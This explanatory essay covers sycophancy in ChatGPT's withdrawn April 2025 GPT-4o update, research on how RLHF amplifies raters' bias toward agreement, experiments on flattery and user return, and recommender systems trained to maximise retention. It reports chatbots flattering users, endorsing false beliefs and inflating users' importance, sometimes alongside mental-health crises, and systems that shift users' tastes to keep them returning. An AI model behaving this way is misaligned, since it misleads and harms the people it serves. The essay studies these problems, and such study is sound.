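In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in its A/B tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Users' approval was part of the reward function, and OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about what it measured before the launch. Unlike in the case of the egg video, the flattering version seems to have brought people back more often.

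### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained new versions of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The reward function combines several signals, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

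Two new reward signals can each pass a test separately and still favor flattery when combined. As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.1 higher than a flattering one, and each new signal scores the flattering reply 0.25 higher. If only one new signal is added, with 20% of the total weight, the candid reply stays ahead by 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.03. If both are added at 20% each, the flattering reply leads by 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04.

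OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new version, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model said it felt slightly off. Several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. No evaluation required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the new version because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

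The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

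### The version people came back to

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company, one that OpenAI's own accounts omit. OpenAI A/B tested several candidates for the update. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

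A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH prolonged conversations too readily and gave too much praise. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

In its own accounts, the company mentions "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests track, but not daily return. Neither source gives the size of the increase or the length of the test. If the four employees are right, OpenAI did not sacrifice retention for a quick gain in approval, because the version with the better ratings also did better on its early measure of retention. A company spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful, though the result for HH suggests that people may also return for the praise.

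The most vocal users hated HH once it reached everyone, but that is compatible with a good test result. Suppose half of all users normally return the next day. If a flattering version raises that rate to 52% for 90% of users and lowers it to 40% for the rest, the average rises to 50.8%, even though one user in ten strongly dislikes the change. On a service this size, half a million angry people would be 0.1% of weekly users.

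The sources also differ on the restored version, whose behaviour OpenAI calls "more balanced". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was a March update known as GG, one of the versions Sam Altman, the chief executive, meant when he called recent updates "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can miss this kind of drift, as well as a hundred small losses of users.

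### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace how a bias among raters becomes a stronger bias in the chatbot. Suppose somebody asks a question that rests on a false belief, and raters compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects the mistake. They choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. The standard method of learning a reward from such choices sets the gap between the two scores to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45), or about 0.2. Training then changes the odds that the chatbot will agree:

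new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap),

where β is the strength of the training. The table applies this formula to a chatbot that starts out agreeing 20% of the time. It assumes that all agreeing replies get the same score and all corrections get another.

| Strength of training, β | Agreeing replies if raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Agreeing replies if raters choose correction 55% of the time |
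|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

The raters in the middle column are close to indifferent, but strong training still produces a chatbot that nearly always agrees. If the raters lean slightly the other way, the same training produces one that almost never does. If the chatbot almost never endorsed false beliefs before training, weak training makes it do so only slightly more often.

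Real replies vary more than this. Raters might mildly prefer most agreeing replies to corrections but strongly dislike the few that contain an absurd compliment. Agreeing replies could then score lower on average than corrections, so very weak training would reduce agreement. Stronger training could reverse this by removing the absurd compliments and producing more of the mild agreement, which is harder to notice.

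Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward functions have such a gap. They took a set of factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections for each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers then picked the best-scoring of several replies, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others. Corrections therefore scored higher in most cases, at least where there was a right answer. Raters have no right answer to check against when a user asks something like whether to forgive a sister.

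Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may be an especially bad source of ratings, because the user who holds the mistaken belief also judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a reward function based on these ratings would reward sycophantic replies more than one based on independent raters, but they haven't tested this.

They also calculate the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. In the example with 55% of raters, the correction is to subtract 0.2 from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. Engineers would need a reliable way to detect such replies, and a chatbot trained against a faulty detector may exploit the detector's faults.

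Training a model to be warm, like training it on approval ratings, can make it more sycophantic. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested models before and after training for warmth, including a user's wrong belief in some questions and leaving it out of others. This separates ordinary mistakes from those caused by the user's belief. A company that only wants a friendlier tone might therefore get more flattery than it intended.

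### What a rating of one reply leaves out

Suppose a man spends several weeks asking a chatbot about leaving his job to sell handmade chess sets. The first reply calls the idea original. He presses thumbs-up and asks about prices, then about how to tell his manager. Each reply is pleasant to read and takes the plan a little further. If the business fails eight months later, he has no button that would lower the first reply's rating. By then the company training the chatbot would have already used that rating.

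People can also misjudge a reply while they're reading it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave novices problem-solving tasks with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant had a mistaken theory about a machine learning model, and the less sycophantic chatbot pointed to the real problem. The participant still believed the theory at the end and rated that chatbot as unreliable. A reward function built from such ratings would penalise the correction. Overall, though, participants found the less sycophantic chatbot more engaging and thought they improved more with it.

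Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* summarises research that makes the same point about safety checks. Most of these checks examine one reply at a time, but a series of replies can do harm even if each one would pass.

Logs of long conversations give some idea of what such a sequence looks like. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Often the chatbot rephrased something the user had written, then added that it was unique and had huge implications. They also found that conversations tended to continue for longer after such messages (*Characterizing the spiral*). The praise may have prolonged the conversations, but a person already absorbed in an idea will also write more and draw more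 praise. The logs come from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Experiments on approval and return

Cheng, Lee and colleagues first compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

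The 49% figure counts only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected what the user had done. For a typical model, fewer than a third of the replies to general requests for advice did either. According to a preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the tests took place between March and August 2025. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5.

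The *Science* paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot agreed with them then rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They still rated its replies as better and trusted it more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points.

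The 13% figure reflects what people said, shortly after a single conversation, about their intention to return. The experiments didn't test whether they came back. The comparison also favours the flattering chatbot, because the other chatbot in the live conversations had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. Some of them were presumably right about their conflict and had nothing to apologise for.

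In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) added an ordinary chatbot to the comparison. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different sets of instructions and measured how each version behaved on standard tests. Then 398 people each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails.

| Instructions | Agrees with users' stated views | Accuracy when a user keeps challenging its answers | How people rated it |
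|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the others |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% | No significant difference from the flattering versions |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

People liked the most accurate version least, but they didn't like the most flattering one any better than the default. If that holds more widely, a company gains approval by making a chatbot somewhat sycophantic but gains nothing by going further, and satisfaction ratings would give it little warning if the model did. Each task had only about 50 people per version, so the study could have missed moderate differences. People discussing a four-day working week also have few chances to catch a chatbot abandoning a correct fact.

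The advice was not detectably worse in these tasks. The emails were about equally good with every version, and people changed their opinions about equally often. Rathje, Ye and colleagues, however, found that talking about politics with a chatbot that agreed with them made people's views more extreme and more certain. In one of their experiments, as PsyPost describes, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with one of several versions of GPT-4o. The results may differ partly because people can become more extreme without changing sides.

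### Three weeks of flattery

In the search test at Bing, the early rise in sessions disappeared within days. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks and found no sign that people tired of a chatbot's praise in the same way. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeing, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or used no chatbot.

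People with the agreeing version felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral version, and the feeling grew. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent as much time with others and their emotional well-being was no different.

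About 16% of participants given a chatbot dropped out, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three versions, so flattery had no detectable effect on whether people stayed. But participants earned a $10 bonus for finishing, so dropping out of the study is a poor proxy for deleting an app.

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose the one they would most want to keep talking to. The agreeing version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to feel it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful. This looks like the gap between impulse and considered preference in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, though a person who wants comfort after a bad day may have chosen sensibly. The other 45% preferred a version that didn't flatter them, so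 a company that made every conversation sycophantic would please the average user but disappoint a large minority.

### Whether anyone has left

No public figures show people leaving ChatGPT because of sycophancy. HH was in general use for only about four days. If changes to a chatbot affect the number of daily users as slowly as ranking changes do on social media, few people would have left in that time.

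Complaints about a chatbot are a poor measure of how many users leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy. About 9.5% expressed serious concern, 10% were positive about the behaviour, and 1.3% described a loss of trust. People who stop using a chatbot may never post about it, and many who complain keep using it.

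There is some evidence that sycophancy repels some people and attracts others. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of whether LGBTQ+ people ask chatbots for personal advice, one participant complained that a chatbot acted like a "yes man". Others valued the affirmation, often because they had no comparable support from people they knew. If this is common, a sycophantic chatbot would lose people who can get advice elsewhere and keep those who can't. The simulated platform of Livella and colleagues similarly ended up with the users it was harming most.

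The most serious reported harm happened to people who kept using the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users had been returning for hours every day, which a daily-return measure would record as a success. Case reports can't establish how many of these crises would have happened anyway. MIT Media Lab researchers, in a study with OpenAI, found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but they caution that this is a correlation. Unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

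### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each launch and hold back a model with behavioural problems even if its A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found it better at recognising mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

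Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, the head of ChatGPT warned staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. If reducing flattery did make people use ChatGPT less, then retaining users conflicted with giving them good advice. The warning is weak evidence that it did, because the warning also described severe competition, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

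OpenAI then let people choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that this will solve the problem, because most of their participants chose the agreeing version after trying the alternatives. A later model, GPT-5.4-mini, still gave in to repeated challenges. With no special instructions, it did so often enough that its accuracy was 22 percentage points lower than when Naveed and Fain told it to put accuracy first.

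## Training systems to reward later visits

After withdrawing its flattering update, OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training ChatGPT. Companies that run feeds have tried something similar for years by rewarding their systems when people come back. This could correct the egg-video error, because a title would lose points if it won a click but kept the viewer from returning. But rewarding return visits is much harder than rewarding clicks, and people also come back to things that aren't good for them.

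A click comes within seconds and is tied to one item, whereas a return visit may come days later, after the person has seen hundreds of items, and also depends on things like weekends and the news. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023) add in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* that very active users tend to return soon anyway, so they can dominate what the system learns.

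Credit for a return visit is hard to divide. Maystre and colleagues describe a listener who finds a podcast through a search and still follows it 60 days later. The recommendation that introduced the show deserves some credit, but it might have had no lasting effect without later recommendations of the same show.

Any one recommendation also makes very little difference. Spotify compared two ways of choosing a single podcast recommendation, one of which led to far more listening to the recommended show. Total podcast listening over the next 60 days was so noisy that a sample of 2.56 million wasn't enough to detect a difference between them. Spotify's method, which uses only listening to the recommended show, had a standard error over 350 times smaller. Matching that precision with total listening would take more than 120,000 times as much data, because the data needed grow with the square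 of the standard error.

### A change too slow to see

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, study the problem with a simulated user and two kinds of item. "Chocolate" gets a strong response but gradually lowers the user's satisfaction, while "kale" gets a weak response but raises it. The expected response is 8 times the user's satisfaction for chocolate and twice the satisfaction for kale. Satisfaction depends on a running score, p:

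satisfaction = 1/(1 + e^(−p/4)).

At each step, the score keeps 90% of its previous value and then gains 1 for kale or loses 1 for chocolate. In the long run, offering only chocolate gets a response of about 0.6 per step, offering only kale gets 1.8, and alternating the two gets 2.6. The best policy offers kale when satisfaction is low and chocolate when it is high.

Suppose a user's satisfaction is 0.5. Chocolate gets an immediate response of 4 and lowers satisfaction to 0.44, while kale gets a response of 1 and raises it to 0.56. The resulting satisfaction levels differ by only 0.12. When the researchers added a typical error of 0.3 to the system's reading of satisfaction, the values it learned for the two items became almost indistinguishable over a wide range. But if the system has to offer the same item five times in a row, satisfaction ends at 0.26 with chocolate or 0.74 with kale,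 and the gap is nearly four times as wide.

Mladenov and colleagues call this advantage amplification. The advantage is the difference in long-run value between the best choice and the next best. When the system holds each choice for several steps, a bad choice does more harm and is therefore easier to recognise. In their simulations with a discount factor of 0.99, holding choices for a few steps nearly doubled the total response. A penalty for switching between items helped less, but it let the system react at once to a sudden change.

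Amplification is most useful over long horizons, where small errors can do the most damage. Suppose that the system works from an incomplete summary of the user's history, so that its predicted probabilities for the user's next state are wrong by at most ε. If r is the largest reward per step, the loss can be as high as

2εr/(1 − γ)³.

This limit grows with the cube of the horizon, compared with the square in the simulation lemma. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.00001 allows a loss of up to 20r out of a possible 100r. The actual loss may be far smaller, especially if one choice is clearly better than the other.

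Holding a choice for k steps can reduce long-run value, because the system can't switch to another choice in the meantime. The loss is at most 2kL/(1 − γ), where L is the most that an item's long-run value can change in one step. The method therefore works best when satisfaction changes slowly, and Google's ad experiments suggest that it does. Mladenov and colleagues tested the method only on simulated users.

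### Short horizons with a bonus

A system can also learn from one session at a time if it gets a bonus at the end for leaving the user likely to return. Mazoure, Mineiro and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Long-Term Metrics in Recommendation Systems using Short-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, start from the formula

purchases per month = purchases per recommendation × recommendations per session × sessions per month.

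A system that treats each session separately can raise the first two factors while lowering the third. For example, suppose recommending a practical product brings 0.5 purchases now and two more sessions this month, while recommending something unfamiliar brings 0.3 purchases now and three more sessions. If each later session is worth 0.4 purchases, the practical recommendation is worth 1.3 purchases in total and the unfamiliar one is worth 1.5. The method estimates the value of later sessions from the existing system's records and adds it to the reward when the current session ends, so the learning algorithm never has to plan a whole month.

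Mazoure and colleagues tested this on three simulators and on a model fitted to 120,000 interactions from a live service, where the goal was to get users to resubscribe. On that model, the method scored −0.29, compared with −1.02 for standard reinforcement learning and −0.69 for the policy that had generated the data. The margins of error for the method and the existing policy overlap, so that improvement is less certain. The researchers left a live test for later. The bonus assumes that users will keep behaving as they did under the old system, so it becomes less reliable as the new system changes their habits.

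### Three systems in use

Spotify, Pinterest and the Chinese video app Kuaishou have used longer-term rewards in live products. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's work.

| | Spotify podcasts | Pinterest | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Days of listening to the recommended show over 60 days | What the user does after opening an item, plus extra credit for new interests | Short gaps between visits, plus watch time and interactions |
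| Learning method | Separate predictions of a first listen and of later listening | Extra predictions added to the existing ranking model | Reinforcement learning that sets the ranking weights |
| Live test | One recommendation followed for 60 days, then a row of recommendations for nine weeks | 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks | Two random groups for more than 100 days |
| Main gain | Podcast listening up 1.7% in week 8 | Weekly users up 0.1% from rewarding deeper sessions | App opens up 0.45%, daily users up 0.2% |

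Spotify scores a podcast that is new to the user by

chance of a first listen × (1 + expected later days of listening).

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen that would bring two more days of listening scores 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and nine more days scores 0.6, so it ranks higher even though fewer people will try it. To predict the later days, Spotify looks at people who found the show anywhere on the app at least 60 days ago.

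In the first test, each user got one recommendation. Among the 63% of users for whom the competing methods didn't all pick the same show, the new method reduced first listens but increased 60-day listening to the recommended show by 81%. That figure doesn't subtract any listening that the show displaced. The nine-week test is more informative because it counted listening to all podcasts. Changing a single row on the home screen increased that total by 1.7%, and the number of people who made at least one lasting discovery rose by 5.4%.

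Spotify's method needs much less data because it ignores everything except the recommended show. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that a poor recommendation may annoy someone enough to close the app, but their score doesn't subtract anything for this. The tests measured listening, so they don't show whether more people kept using Spotify.

Pinterest's engineers first looked for early signs that people would come back more often. They studied people who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and asked what distinguished the roughly 4% who were active at least three days a week for the next two weeks. People who clicked on many items were more likely to become this active, but they were less likely to once the engineers adjusted for how many items each person had seen. Saving items and following a trail of related ones remained good signs. The evidence is only correlational,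 and free time could again explain some of it.

The system predicts what will follow if a user opens an item, and gives credit for later actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots. It also penalises items that people open and quickly abandon. At first, this penalty applied to any visit shorter than a second. Overall results improved, but over a longer period the less active users became less engaged and less likely to return. These users often go on to save or click after only half a second, so the engineers halved the limit for them. In a month-long test, daily and weekly user numbers then showed positive trends among both less active and more active users.

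Kuaishou rewards return visits more directly. Each time a user asks for more videos, the system chooses eight weights for predicted responses such as likes, comments and watch time, and shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. One neural network, the critic, learns to predict the gaps before the user's future visits. Another, the actor, learns to choose weights that shorten those gaps. The discount factor is 0.95 per visit, which gives a horizon of around 20 visits. To reduce noise, the system compares each gap with the expected gap. It also learns separate policies for more and less active users.

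In a simulator built from public data, a simple version that rewarded only the next return produced an average gap between visits of 2.00 days. Counting later returns too reduced the gap to 1.96 days. Adding the techniques for noise and delay, which make the signal easier to learn from, reduced it to 1.89 days, a larger reduction than counting later returns gave.

In the live test, the gains grew slowly for 80 days and then rose sharply until day 100. Cai and colleagues don't explain the jump. They compared their system with an older method of searching for ranking weights, so some of the gain may come from choosing new weights at every request rather than from rewarding return visits. The share of users who came back on the seventh day rose by only 0.063%. *SWIM* (2026) reports that another change to Kuaishou's ranking raised a different seven-day retention measure by 0.048% after one week.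 Small percentages still matter because the app now has over 400 million daily users, and 0.2% of that is 800,000 people.

### Correcting the ranking instead

A company can also keep its existing reward and add a term for quality or for users' own opinions. Each of these scores applies to one item, so the company doesn't need to divide the credit for a return visit among items.

The longest tests are of quality scores. After two years, activity was lower on a version of Facebook's feed that lacked some of its quality terms. Demoting tabloid-style videos raised YouTube's watch time within three months. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a more recent test of filters that remove stale items. Over two months, people with the filters dismissed 0.16% fewer items and responded positively 0.26% more often than a holdout group. The test's main results don't include retention.

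Some platforms survey people about a particular post or video, for example by asking whether it was worth their time. Few people answer, so the platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at their 2024 workshop used such surveys. One platform's predictions typically correlated at only about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Several platforms had found that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

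Companies have since reported higher retention after using survey answers to rank content. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that adding predicted survey answers to the last stage of ranking on a social media platform increased retention in large A/B tests and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also reports higher retention. Meta asked users to rate "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) found gains in watch time and a seven-day retention measure, but its test lasted only a week.

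Surveys can also reduce bad experiences. After one platform launched the model described in *USM* (2024), reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. In a 15-day test at Facebook, using predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts cut views of misinformation by 12%.

Much of the evidence for quality scores is second-hand. The Kuaishou experiment has a published method and ran for over three months, but it tested several changes at once. The survey results are the most direct evidence that using people's opinions can improve a ranking, though a short test can't show whether the gains last.

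### When returning is the wrong goal

Retention is closer than clicks to what a company wants, but it is only a proxy for what users want. Kuaishou's reward is lower for someone who finishes an enjoyable evening on the app and returns the next night than for someone who closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later out of habit. The system also gets a higher reward if it changes people's tastes in ways that bring them back, whether or not they would have wanted the change.

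Lock-in affects the system's choices only if recommendations can increase it. If a woman keeps an app because her family's messages are there, she will come back whichever videos she sees, so the reward is the same for all of them. But if the system encourages her to save many items, she may find it harder to leave, even if she comes to like the service less.

A longer horizon can make this worse. Suppose that videos with a proper ending get 1 click per visit and a 90% chance of return, while cliffhangers get 0.95 clicks and a 91% chance. A system that maximizes clicks over up to 13 visits chooses proper endings, but with 14 or more it chooses cliffhangers, which get 10.6 clicks on average over a user's lifetime compared with 10. If people regret the extra visits, the longer horizon has made the feed worse for them.

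*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2021) simulates a related conflict. Users in the model either cooperate with their neighbours in a network or cheat them, and look for a new contact only when a neighbour cheats. A recommender that earns a point for each new connection can therefore gain by keeping cheats in the network. Systems trained this way usually left the simulated society worse off than systems trained to increase cooperation. The model is too simple to show how often this happens on real platforms.

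Live products provide some evidence of the conflict. ChatGPT's flattering version apparently brought people back more often, and Cunningham has observed that abusive and hateful material can raise retention. But Spotify, Pinterest and Kuaishou didn't ask people in their live tests whether they were glad to have come back. Pinterest did find that people hid and reported fewer items when its system penalized items that people quickly abandoned, which suggests that they weren't returning to a feed they disliked more.

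### Limits, questions and welfare measures

One safeguard is to limit how far training can move the system from its existing behaviour. Kuaishou's training gives less weight to examples where the new policy would depart far from the old one. Cai and colleagues added this because delayed rewards made training unstable, but didn't test whether it protects users. The best evidence that such limits prevent reward hacking is still Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, where limiting changes to the whole mix of states and actions worked better than limiting changes to actions alone. Such a limit also preserves any harm the old system was already doing.

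Asking users directly can reveal visits they regret, if the question is good. Meta's question about interests would probably miss a change in tastes, because someone the feed has drawn into an unhealthy obsession may truthfully give the next video five out of five. Asking whether something was "worth your time" seems more relevant, but workshop participants found that people rarely chose below 4 on a five-point scale. If a company keeps whichever question best predicts retention, the answers can't provide an independent check on retention. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how Meta judged reactions to its chatbot partly by how well they predicted whether users would return.

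Some platforms let people say what they want to see. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system on Instagram Reels that follows users' declared interests and holds back topics they ask to avoid. In a randomised test, unwanted topics reappeared 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often at 28 days when the system lowered the rank of similar videos as well as filtering out the topic itself. The effect lasted, which is useful to someone who wants to break a habit. But few people use such controls. When Instagram let people hide like counts, only 0.72% chose to do so, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

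A company can also measure welfare without training on it, and reject changes that reduce it. General well-being is difficult to use for this because ranking changes have little effect on it. By the rule of thumb used earlier, reliably detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes about 160,000 answers in each group. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major ranking change in 2018 and found no difference in well-being compared with a six-month holdout.

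Narrower questions are more likely to detect a change. When Instagram hid likes, users' reports of comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2%, but general well-being didn't change. Narrow measures can also cover the people most at risk, whom an average may hide. For example, diet videos may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a proposed change to YouTube's recommender that aims to show less unhealthy content to the 5% of users who see the most of it.
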